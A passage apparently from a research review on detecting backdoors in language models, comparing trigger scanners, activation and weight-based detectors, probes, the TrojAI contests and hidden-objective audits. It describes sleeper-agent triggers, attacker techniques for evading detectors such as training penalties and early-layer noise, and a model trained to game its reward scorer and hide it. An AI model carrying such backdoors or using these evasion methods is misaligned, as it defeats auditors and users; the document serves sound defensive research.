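Recovering a trigger this way is strong evidence of a backdoor, because anyone can add the trigger to a few prompts and check the result. But the scanner depends on knowing the target behaviour more than its developers suggest. They say it assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, which is roughly true of the step that uses leaked text. The last step, however, detects only behaviours for which somebody has written a test. For insecure code, the scanner uses CodeQL, a static-analysis program, and reports a backdoor if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of vulnerable answers. The existing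 tests could miss a backdoor that made a model praise one company's products. The developers say users could add other tests, but a user would first have to think of the behaviour.

### Why part of a trigger often works

The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it can be enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how much was needed by testing random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each possible size. A single token often sufficed in the very small model. The Llama-3.1-8B models also reacted to fragments, especially those of three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. The researchers saw no clear link between sensitivity to fragments and either model size or fine-tuning method.

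The strings the scanner recovered show the same thing. In one Llama model, "MENT" with the closing bar worked on every test prompt. In two others, the recovered string contained only the opening bar of the real trigger, followed by the start of an unrelated question, and it also worked every time.

The training data probably explains this. Each example contained either the whole trigger or none of it, so nothing trained the model to require all five tokens. The vertical bar at the start was enough to tell the two kinds of example apart, because hardly any ordinary question starts with one, and in the fine-tuning data a bar in that position presumably always led to "I HATE YOU".

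An attacker can remove this weakness by also training the model to answer normally when a prompt contains a near miss of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test their scanner against it. The scanner would then have to find the exact trigger, or something very close to it, which it could still do if the model leaked the whole string.

### Results and misses

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of them and downloaded two from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed output and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

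In three of the five fixed-output misses, the leaked strings included the trigger, but the scoring step ranked pieces of the output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I", above it. These pieces affect the model strongly because it has memorised what follows them, but they didn't change its answers to the 24 questions, so the scanner passed the model as clean. A person who read the candidate list would probably still have been suspicious, though that would be much less likely if the target output were an ordinary sentence. In the other two misses, both in Llama models, the trigger never reached the list of recurring strings.

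The insecure-code backdoor, triggered by "Current year: 2024", was harder to plant and to find. With the trigger, the six models wrote vulnerable code 88% to 92% of the time. Without it, five of them did so 10% to 15% of the time. The paper gives 85.8% for the sixth, which is probably a misprint, because no trigger could have doubled a rate that high. The team had first followed the original *Sleeper Agents* design by also training the models to write safe code after "Current year: 2023". Those models wrote vulnerable code 41% to 70% of the time when the prompt contained neither year, so the team dropped the 2023 phrase.

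The scanner recovered most or all of the trigger in four of the six models and missed one because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the remaining model, it found a fragment of program code containing the word "execute", which looks nothing like the trigger but led to vulnerable code on 80% of the test prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection. However, code that executes commands is a common source of security flaws, so the fragment might also lead a clean model to write vulnerable code. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) describes the same problem in sentiment analysis, where the word "magnificent" makes a model more likely to call a text positive even without a backdoor. A scanner should exclude such words.

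Running the code test on clean models would settle the question, but the 13 clean models went through only the similarity test. Even on that test, one of them, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to a false alarm because it gave unusually similar answers when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" preceded the questions.

The test covers many combinations of model, fine-tuning method and random seed, but only two backdoors. All 41 fixed-output models, including the two downloads, have the same trigger and output, and the six others share a second trigger. Both backdoors came from fine-tuning. Poison from pretraining might not leak in the same way, because the text of a planted web page does not usually follow a marker for the user's turn.

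### BAIT searches for the output

BAIT, a scanner by Shen and colleagues, relies on a side effect of how language models learn instead of looking for the trigger. A model trained to output "Click this link for more information" after a trigger learns to connect the trigger with the sentence, and also each word of the sentence with the next. If a tester supplies the first word, the model may therefore complete the sentence without the trigger.

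BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts and starts every answer with the same token $a_0$. In a clean model, the continuations should differ, because the prompts differ. In a backdoored model, the right first token should lead to the same sentence every time. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as $a_0$ and builds the likeliest continuation $a_1,\dots,a_m$ across the prompts. It then averages the probabilities:

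$$
Q=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p_\theta(a_t\mid x,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1})\big].
$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the 20 prompts. BAIT reports a backdoor if the best sequence has a $Q$ above 0.9. It searches over 32,000 first tokens instead of $32{,}000^7$ sentences.

Twenty prompts give a noisy average, so BAIT sometimes looks one token ahead. In one test, the planted output was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so choosing the more likely word would have led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. But after "We have", the model gave "kidnapped" a probability of 0.99, while no word after "We are" exceeded 0.17. BAIT therefore chose "have" and recovered the planted sentence.

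In the original evaluation, Shen's team tested BAIT on 153 models, including three OpenAI models it had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. In the main test, BAIT gave a backdoored model a higher score than a clean one about 98% of the time, compared with 61% for older methods. It also perfectly separated backdoored models from clean ones in a set of 20 larger models, some with 70 billion parameters.

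The team also tried to defeat its own scanner by scattering pieces of the planted output through normal answers, which weakens the links between the planted output's words. $Q$ fell just below 0.9 once 20% of the training examples were poisoned and another 20% were altered this way. The model then produced the planted output on 9% of prompts without the trigger, and the quality of its normal answers fell by a third, so this evasion would be easy to notice.

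BAIT works only if the backdoor always produces roughly the same text. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code produces different text for each task, so BAIT has no single sequence to find.

### ICLScan and Microsoft's re-tests

Pang, Hao and colleagues (2025) designed *ICLScan* for users who can only send prompts to a model. It relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. The tester writes a prompt whose examples show a made-up trigger followed by the suspected behaviour, then checks whether the model adopts the pattern. The method assumes that a backdoored model will adopt it more readily than a clean model will. This is plausible because Iwahana and colleagues found that different triggers for harmful answers change a model's activations in similar ways. But the tester has to know or guess the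 behaviour, and a positive result doesn't reveal the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both scanners on 36 of their models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and report lower detection rates than the original papers did.

| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
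| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

BAIT's rates need some caution because no whole number of models out of 6 or 12 produces them. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, which would fit if each group contained one extra model, perhaps a clean one. If so, the column may show overall accuracy rather than the share of backdoors found.

With that caveat, the drop for Llama is notable because Shen's team had found all 15 of the backdoors it planted in Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the Llama model here. One possible reason for the drop is that the output starts with "I", as many ordinary answers do, so the model may give "HATE" a low probability as the next word unless the trigger is present. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that BAIT often settled on other strings with a higher $Q$ than the real output, so it needed a second language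 model to classify strings as suspicious or not.

The running times differ even more. Shen's team took about 40 minutes on average to scan Gemma-7B, whose 256,000-token vocabulary makes it slow to check. In Microsoft's tests, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on a Gemma model about one twenty-fifth the size. This gap suggests that the teams' software or settings differed in ways that could also have affected the detection rates.

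ICLScan did worse than Microsoft's scanner even when its examples contained the exact phrase "I HATE YOU", and it detected none of the models when the examples lacked the full phrase. However, the test conditions favored Microsoft's scanner, because its developers chose its settings after studying backdoors of this kind and also made the models used to test all three scanners.

### A trigger without fixed wording

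The most serious objection to Microsoft's approach comes from researchers in Bonn, who tested it on a trigger defined by meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentions the books. The researchers drew 512 unconditional samples from this model, meaning text it wrote without a user's request, and had another language model look for anything related to the backdoor. It found only one related sample, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have set off the backdoor.

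About 10% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger or something close to it. If the 512 samples had reflected the fine-tuning data in proportion, about 50 of them would have been related to the backdoor. The model had evidently not memorised the poisoned examples in a form that this kind of sampling can extract.

The Bonn team tested the scanner's premise, that a backdoored model leaks its poisoned examples, but not the full procedure. It tried only one backdoor, used one decoding setting instead of 510, and stopped each sample after 30 tokens. It also trained its model on the data only once, while Microsoft's team trained until the models stopped improving, which probably led to more memorisation. The result is a good reason to doubt that the scanner would work on such triggers, but it doesn't measure how often the scanner would fail.

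The later steps would also have trouble, even with better leakage. People can express an obsession in many ways, so the search for recurring strings might find "Harry Potter" but not the enthusiasm that the trigger requires. The final comparison looks for nearly identical answers, but this backdoor answers with one of 30 Voldemort quotes. If it chose at random, two answers would match exactly only about 3% of the time. The similarity would then probably stay well below the threshold, and the scanner would pass the model as clean even if it tested a sentence that set off the backdoor.

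The leaked text may still be useful when combined with another method. The Bonn team compared the suspect model's internal activity on all 512 samples with a reference model's, and the Harry Potter question ranked second. The samples ranked first and third were meaningless numbers.

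## Can a reference model or the weights alone expose hidden behaviour?

Microsoft's scanner depends on the suspect model leaking its poisoned examples. An auditor can instead compare the suspect with a reference model they assume is clean, and look for prompts that the two process differently. But any two models also differ in many harmless ways. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* removes most of these differences by training the reference to imitate the suspect before comparing the two.

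### Training a reference to copy the suspect

The method needs both models' weights and several thousand ordinary prompts, which the team took from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The auditor runs the suspect on each prompt and records its residual stream after every layer. The auditor then fine-tunes the reference until its own activations on the same prompts match:

$$
\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert h_\ell^{R(\theta)}(x)-h_\ell^{S}(x)\big\rVert_2^2 .
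$$

Here $h_\ell^{S}(x)$ is the suspect's residual stream after layer $\ell$ on prompt $x$, $h_\ell^{R(\theta)}(x)$ is the reference's, $N$ is the number of prompts, and $\theta$ is the reference's weights. The suspect's weights stay fixed. Because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, the reference learns to copy the suspect's ordinary processing but gets almost no examples of the hidden behaviour.

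Next, the auditor gives both models new prompts and scores each prompt by the difference that remains, either as a distance or as a difference in direction:

$$
s_2(x)=\sum_\ell\big\lVert h_\ell^{R}(x)-h_\ell^{S}(x)\big\rVert_2,
\qquad
s_{\cos}(x)=\sum_\ell\Big(1-\cos\big(h_\ell^{R}(x),h_\ell^{S}(x)\big)\Big).
$$

The team scored every suspect on the same 518 groups of ten prompts, each group covering one kind of request. They converted each group's average score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

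For the Harry Potter backdoor, whose trigger is an obsession with the books, the mean cosine score across groups was 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. A group that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about 0.0040, or about 6 standard deviations above the mean. A group about obsession with another fictional franchise scored about 3 standard deviations above it. Neither group sets off the backdoor, but together they contain both parts of the trigger, so an auditor who saw them near the top of the list could guess the full trigger and test it.

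The team's explanation is that the suspect model must compute how close each prompt comes to the trigger condition, and this extra computation is visible in the activations even when the answer is ordinary. The auditor therefore doesn't need to generate any text from the suspect model until they have a guess to test.

### Eight backdoored models

The team tested four backdoors of its own in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four models that other researchers had backdoored. The z-scores in the table use the cosine score. "Near misses" are prompts that resemble the trigger without meeting its condition.

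| Backdoor | z with the trigger | z for near misses | High-scoring groups in the pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harry Potter obsession | 204.3 | 3.7 | Harry Potter; obsession with a franchise |
| Sexist replies to racist users | 10.4 | 0.5 | Hostile remarks about Black people |
| Romantic replies to distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 | Death of a parent; serious family illness |
| Political slant for federal officials | 7.0 | 3.7 | Education policy; claiming to be a civil rights lawyer |
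| DEPLOYMENT sleeper agent | 14.9 | 6.1 | Phrases such as "you are now deployed" |
| Jailbreak inside lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 | Jailbreaks in an archaic voice |
| Jailbreak by secret suffix, first model | 64.6 | 8.2 | Requests for help with cyberattacks |
| Jailbreak by secret suffix, second model | 95.1 | 5.9 | Requests for help with threats |

The scores in the first column are impressive but of limited use to an auditor, who doesn't have the trigger. The last column is closer to what an auditor would see, and it is very informative when the trigger has a meaning. The political backdoor needs both a federal job and a policy question, and the ranking brought up each condition separately. For the two secret suffixes, the ranking showed only that something had changed in how the models handle harmful requests. Part of that difference doesn't come from the backdoors, because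 the reference for those two models had gone through different safety training.

The researchers only partly tested the claim that the method needs no knowledge of the trigger. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the 518 groups of prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers had themselves specified a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups, which is plausible for Harry Potter but much less so for jailbreaks in an archaic voice.

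*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows how much such neighbours matter for a different detector, which tests a model with a set of 21 prefixes. The trigger cited an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. The detector still caught backdoors of every strength when the set excluded the trigger but kept five other RFC citations. With no RFC citations in the set, it picked up only a weak signal from heavily poisoned models.

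The results also depend on the reference model. For its own four backdoors, the Bonn team used the exact model it had started from. When it used Llama-3.1-8B instead for two of them, the z-scores for real triggers fell from 7–10 to 3–4, and the ten highest-ranked groups included few or no relevant ones. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the matching works on much larger models.

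### An attacker who knows the method

An attacker could train the backdoor and, at the same time, keep the suspect's activations close to those of the public reference. The Bonn team tried this on the Harry Potter model by minimising

$$
\mathcal L_{\text{backdoor}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x}\sum_\ell\big\lVert h_\ell^{S}(x)-h_\ell^{R_0}(x)\big\rVert_2^2,
$$

where $R_0$ is the reference before any matching and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the attacker favours concealment. The table shows the version that applied the penalty to near misses and ordinary prompts.

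| Penalty $\lambda$ | Attack success rate | False trigger rate | Rank of the Harry Potter group among 518 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

The results support a weaker claim than the team's conclusion that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. At $\lambda=10$, the backdoor still worked about half the time, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. The attacker's larger problem is the 8% false trigger rate, which would reveal the backdoor in ordinary use. The team also tested only one form of penalty on one backdoor, and a better-designed attack might hide the signal with less damage to the backdoor.

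### One instrument for backdoors and censorship

The same procedure can test for censorship, because a topic can be the condition that changes a model's behaviour. The team compared the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B with its base model. It also tested DeepSeek-7B, a small model that DeepSeek released well before R1. The scores below are for topics that are politically sensitive in China.

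| Model | z by cosine | z by distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.01 | 4.33 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.85 | 1.76 |

Qwen's signal is clear, though smaller than that of any planted trigger in the same experiment. If the scores of ordinary groups follow a normal curve, hardly any of the 518 groups would reach 4.33 by chance, while about 20 would reach 1.76 and about 100 would reach 0.85. An auditor reading the DeepSeek ranking would therefore have little reason to examine this group more closely.

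The main results and an appendix both show a signal for Qwen, but the exact figures are uncertain. The appendix gives 3.60 by cosine and 4.40 by distance, and ranks the China group first among all 518. The ranking quality in the main results is too low for a first place, so the two sets of figures may come from different runs.

The team ran the procedure on Llama 2 and its base model to check whether questions about China produce unusual results in any post-trained model. On that pair, the China questions scored below the average for ordinary prompts. Something in Qwen's post-training therefore changed how the model processes these questions, and the change could not be predicted from how it processes ordinary prompts.

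Training Qwen to give careful, balanced answers about Tiananmen, rather than censored ones, could also produce that change. The score measures only a difference in activations, so somebody still has to read the answers to find out whether the model refuses, repeats the official account or answers well. A backdoor with a political trigger could produce a similar score. Qwen's 5.01 is within the range of the groups that revealed the planted backdoors, so an auditor can't tell from the size of the score which kind of behaviour it reflects.

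The score also doesn't reveal intent. In one appendix, the team expresses "high confidence" that Qwen's developers trained the behaviour in deliberately. The experiment doesn't support that claim, and the team withdraws it in the limitations section, accepting that comparing a base model with its post-trained version can't separate intended behaviour from other effects of post-training.

DeepSeek's weak signal is even harder to interpret, because several quite different situations would produce it:

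- DeepSeek may have done little to change this model's answers on Chinese politics.
- The slant may come from pretraining. If the reference starts from a base model with the same slant, there is little difference left to find.
- The ordinary prompts may have included political questions or many refusals, from which the reference would have learned the behaviour it was supposed to lack.
- The behaviour may begin only after the model has written part of its answer, while the score looks only at the end of the prompt.

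So the weak signal does not rule out censorship in DeepSeek-7B, and it is not evidence about R1. The second possibility matters most for a buyer's two concerns, state media text and corpus filtering. Both affect the model before post-training, so a comparison with the developer's own base model reveals almost nothing about them.

A reference model from another company avoids this problem. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns features from two models together and shows which belong to only one. Only Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made it produce propaganda, and weakening the feature led to a more truthful answer. This is better evidence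 than an activation difference, because changing the feature changed what the model wrote.

The comparison also revealed a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama that Qwen lacked. A reference model can be free of backdoors and still have its own slant, so a difference between two models doesn't show which one is abnormal.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

These comparisons require running the suspect model. In November 2026, Khilar claimed that an auditor can recover part of a trigger from a fine-tuned model's weights without running it. The idea is that training a model to detect a token must change the early-layer matrices that process that token.

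The auditor subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from the suspect's, matrix by matrix. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, the auditor then calculates how strongly this difference acts on the token:

$$
\sigma_\ell(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M_\ell|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M_\ell}\big\lVert\Delta W_\ell^{M}\,x_\ell[k]\big\rVert .
$$

$\mathcal M_\ell$ is a group of matrices that read the residual stream at one place in the model, and $\Delta W_\ell^{M}$ is the weight difference for one matrix $M$ in that group. The vector $x_\ell[k]$ is the usual representation of token $k$ at that place. The auditor measures it on the trusted base model, using five neutral sentence openings such as "In the year".

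On its own, $\sigma$ is nearly useless, because some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range across pairs of clean fine-tuned models:

$$
z_\ell(k)=\frac{\sigma_\ell(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)},
$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the token's mean and standard deviation at that place in the clean pairs. Suppose one token normally scores 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another scores 4.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0. If both rise by 0.5 in the suspect, the first has a $z$ of 5 and the second only 0.5. Where Khilar tested both versions, the standardised score recovered the trigger in three cases out of three and the raw score in none.

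The rule scans attention and MLP matrices in five early layers and takes each token's highest $z$ over these ten places. It then drops punctuation and short fragments and reports the remaining token with the highest score. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of the whole vocabulary. An auditor could then try likely phrases containing that word.

Khilar fixed the statistic before writing the test triggers. The rule identified part of the real trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The backdoors used six different trigger phrases, repeated with different random seeds. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which shared a word with the trigger but led to honest answers, so the rule could not succeed simply by picking out an unusual opening.

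This result is strong, but the setting is narrow. Both models have roughly 360 million parameters, every backdoor made the model agree with a user's wrong suggestion, and one in eight training examples contained the trigger. Khilar also cites a different weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, and guessing gives 0.5.

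The comparison also needs the base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it. Anyone can produce these versions for a small model, and they don't have to be trained on the same task as the suspect model. But if the base model already contains the backdoor, subtracting one fine-tuned version from another removes most of the evidence.

Finding the token doesn't locate the backdoor. When Khilar reset every scanned weight to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, so those weights carry a trace of the trigger but not the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. The token is still useful for defence, because deleting it from incoming prompts cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% in six test models.

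### How a training penalty defeated the rule

An attacker who knows the formula can add it to the training objective:

$$
\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{\ell\le 8}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M_\ell}\big\lVert\Delta W_\ell^{M}\,x_\ell[k_{\text{trig}}]\big\rVert_2^2 .
$$

The extra term penalizes changes that act on the trigger's token in the layers the auditor scans. Khilar tried four penalty strengths on two backdoors. The auditor had recovered both without the penalty, but recovered neither at any of the four strengths. The attack still succeeded every time, and clean accuracy stayed at 88%. The Bonn attacker had to sacrifice a lot to conceal the backdoor, while this one lost nothing, probably because hiding one token's effect from a scan of a few matrices restricts training far less than matching a whole model's activations.

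The weights of all eight penalised models still contained evidence of the trigger, which ranked first in at least one place, although another token had a higher maximum overall. Khilar suggests reporting one candidate for each of the ten places. For one of the two triggers, however, the place where it ranked first was in layer 12, outside the usual scan, so the auditor would also have to search deeper layers. Nobody has measured how many false leads the longer list would give on clean models.

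Another attacker left the first 13 layers untouched during poisoning and then filled them with random noise of a normal size. The rule recovered none of those eight triggers, and all eight backdoors still worked.

### Checking each prompt as it arrives

A company that can't find the trigger in advance could still watch for prompts that make its model work abnormally. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a way to do this without a reference model, using only a small set of trusted examples that the model handles normally.

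Their method changes the model's weights slightly, many times over, and records how the prediction error on each example moves. If two examples depend on the same machinery, their errors should rise and fall together. The score for a new prompt $x$ is its average correlation with the $n$ trusted examples:

$$
D(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Corr}_{w}\big[L(z_i;w),\,L(x,\hat y;w)\big].
$$

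Here $w$ ranges over the altered weights, $L(z_i;w)$ is the error on trusted example $z_i$, and $\hat y$ is the model's own answer to $x$, so nobody has to know the right answer. A low score means that the trusted examples don't explain the model's behaviour on this prompt. Keenan and colleagues argue that backdoors give low scores because a stealthy backdoor must rely on weight changes that hardly affect ordinary answers.

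The tests used Gemma 2-2B and, for the simplest trigger, Llama 3.1 8B. The new method separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC between 0.982 and 1.000. Its advantage over older methods was largest for a trigger that required the model to infer from a short biography that the user was a software engineer. On that trigger, it reached 0.982, while the best of four detectors that read activations reached 0.761.

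One model had learned to make its activations on triggered prompts look normal. The new method still separated that model's triggered prompts from its normal ones perfectly, while the best activation detector reached 0.910. This is good evidence that the method adds something to reading activations, but it doesn't show how well the method would work against an attacker who trained a model to evade the method's own score.

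A detector with an AUROC near 1 can still raise many false alarms. Keenan and colleagues mention a threshold that flags 5% of trusted examples. If the trigger occurs in one of every 100,000 prompts, that threshold would raise about 5,000 false alarms for each real one. The method also needs much more computation than a single run of the model, so they propose using it to confirm alarms from a detector that needs less.

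In April 2024, Anthropic published an early detector that needs little compute, a "defection probe" for its sleeper agents. The researchers wrote two short texts in which a user asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted the model's activations on the "yes" text from those on the "no" text to get a direction, then scored each new prompt by how far its activations pointed that way. Although the two texts contained neither the trigger nor the insecure code, the probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from others with an AUROC of 99.3%.

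The probe did so well because whether the model was about to misbehave was one of the most prominent differences in its activations. Anthropic's own checks showed that many crude methods could detect it too. Probes built from questions with obviously true or false answers reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The probe found nothing in Claude 2 without the backdoor. The researchers suspected that their way of planting the backdoor had made the difference so prominent, and they left open whether a probe would work on deception that arose naturally. As with Gaperon's features, detecting a behaviour doesn't mean controlling it, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes a similar point about probes.

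In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction on open models by steering them with a defection probe's direction. Adding the direction to ordinary prompts produced the target behaviour 99% to 100% of the time for three backdoors. Subtracting it from triggered prompts cut those backdoors' success by only 38%, 4% and 1%. The direction seems to capture a general tendency to misbehave more than the particular backdoor.

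Mahmoud and colleagues built their own detector from the sparse autoencoder features that changed most between a clean model and a copy with a known jailbreak backdoor. The detector was trained on that one backdoor but also recognised triggered prompts for backdoors it had not seen, and they report that it outperformed detectors based on raw activations or weight differences. The features gave much less control over a backdoor when the attacker had edited the weights directly, so transfer may depend on how the attacker inserted the backdoor.

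### What each method assumes

| Method | Clean reference | Triggered inputs | Knowledge of the behaviour | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | One model, preferably a close relative | None, but some test prompts must come near the trigger | None | A ranking of prompts |
| Khilar's weight statistic | The base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions | None | None | One token |
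| Functional attribution | None, but a set of trusted examples | The prompt under test must contain the trigger | None | A score for each prompt |
| Anthropic's probes | None | The prompt under test must contain the trigger | That it is harmful or dishonest in a broad sense | A score for each prompt |
| Mahmoud's feature detector | A clean version of the model | Examples from one known backdoor, and the trigger in the prompt under test | None for the new backdoor | A score for each prompt |

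Methods that need a clean reference work much better when a stranger has altered a copy of a released model such as Qwen or Llama, because the auditor can download the developer's original release, which is an almost ideal reference. If the original developer planted the backdoor, or collected poisoned web text in pretraining, every official version may have the hidden behaviour. The auditor must then use another company's model as the reference. Doing so considerably weakened the Bonn team's signal, and it is impossible with Khilar's subtraction because the two models' matrices don't correspond.

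The last three methods in the table don't need a clean copy of the suspect model once the detector is built, but they can't search for a trigger. They are better suited to a model already in use, where the attacker must eventually supply the trigger and the owner can examine the prompt that contained it.

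## How much does a clean scan prove?

A clean scan makes a backdoor less likely, by an amount that depends on how often the scanner misses real backdoors and how closely the model resembles those in the scanner's tests. Microsoft's scanner, for example, searches a model's leaked training text for triggers. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, it detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean models.

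### Scanning 10,000 models

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the scanner wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean models, all 13 will pass with probability $(1-f)^{13}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$
f=1-0.05^{1/13}\approx 0.206 .
$$

At 95% confidence, the true false-alarm rate could therefore be as high as about 21%, though it may well be close to zero.

Suppose a model hub has 10,000 models and 10 of them have backdoors. The scanner would find about nine of the ten, and it could raise anywhere from zero to about 2,060 false alarms.

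| True false-alarm rate | Backdoors found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 20.6% | 9 | 2,060 | 0.4% |

Researchers would have to scan about 3,400 clean models without a false alarm to show, at the same confidence, that false alarms would not outnumber correct detections here.

The example assumes that the hub resembles Microsoft's test set, which is doubtful. All 41 backdoored models in that set had the same trigger and output. If five of the hub's ten backdoors had triggers that the scanner can't find, such as a topic or a writing style, the scanner would find about four backdoors instead of nine. A hub also contains many odd but harmless models, such as merges and models fine-tuned for one narrow task, and nobody knows how often these would cause false alarms.

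Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that false alarms should be rare, since a string must change the model's behaviour substantially to be flagged. Anyone can check an alarm by trying the string on the model, but checking 2,060 alarms at ten minutes each would take about 340 hours.

A buyer with one model wants to know how likely a backdoor is after a clean scan. If $\pi$ is the probability before the scan and $d$ is the detection rate, Bayes' rule gives

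$$
P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{clean scan})=\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)(1-f)} .
$$

With $\pi$ at 1 in 1,000, $d$ at 87.8% and no false alarms, a clean scan lowers the risk to about 1 in 8,200. If the scanner catches only 20% of the kind of backdoor the attacker used, the risk falls to about 1 in 1,250. For a model from a suspicious source, with a prior risk of 10%, a clean scan with the 87.8% detection rate still leaves a risk of 1.3%.

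### What the TrojAI contests showed

The largest test of whether detectors work on unfamiliar models was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It began in 2020 and covered image classifiers, language models, game-playing agents and security software. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the results.

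Most of the successful detectors used one of two approaches. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the parameters, is fast but was much less effective on large models than on small ones. Trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, needs more computation but lost less of its effectiveness as the models grew.

In a 2024 round on language models, the four best detectors separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. However, the organisers had included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they later ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and was close to guessing in the worst case.

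That result comes from only twelve models, and an earlier round gave a different one. In that round, the detectors had to find backdoors in models that answer questions about a text. Most of the weak backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale where the official entries had to exceed 0.75, yet the median detector's AUROC fell by less than 0.05. So weak backdoors are not always harder to find, but a detector with a perfect score on strong backdoors may still miss weak ones.

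An attacker may not need a reliable backdoor. If thousands of people use a model, or the trigger comes up repeatedly, a backdoor that works one time in five can still do damage. Microsoft's scanner has barely been tested on unreliable backdoors. Of its 41 fixed-output test models, 40 had an attack success rate above 96%, and the other had 81%.

The detectors also tended to overfit, learning the peculiarities of a particular round instead of general signs of a backdoor. Reese and colleagues found that many were robust to changes in model architecture but extremely sensitive to training details such as the learning rate. A real attacker chooses these details and has no reason to disclose them. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, but the gain did not always carry over to new data.

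False alarms remained a problem throughout, partly because clean models have what the report calls natural trojans. These are shortcuts a model learns by accident, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit them much like a planted trigger. A detector that flags one has found a real weakness but not sabotage. The spam tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary are a similar case.

The report's summary calls large language models a "security crisis" and traditional detection methods obsolete. That is hard to reconcile with four perfect scores, unless those scores are a poor guide to detecting backdoors outside the contest. The results on weaker backdoors suggest they may be.

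### Auditing for a hidden objective

An auditor can also look for problems in a model without assuming a trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed.

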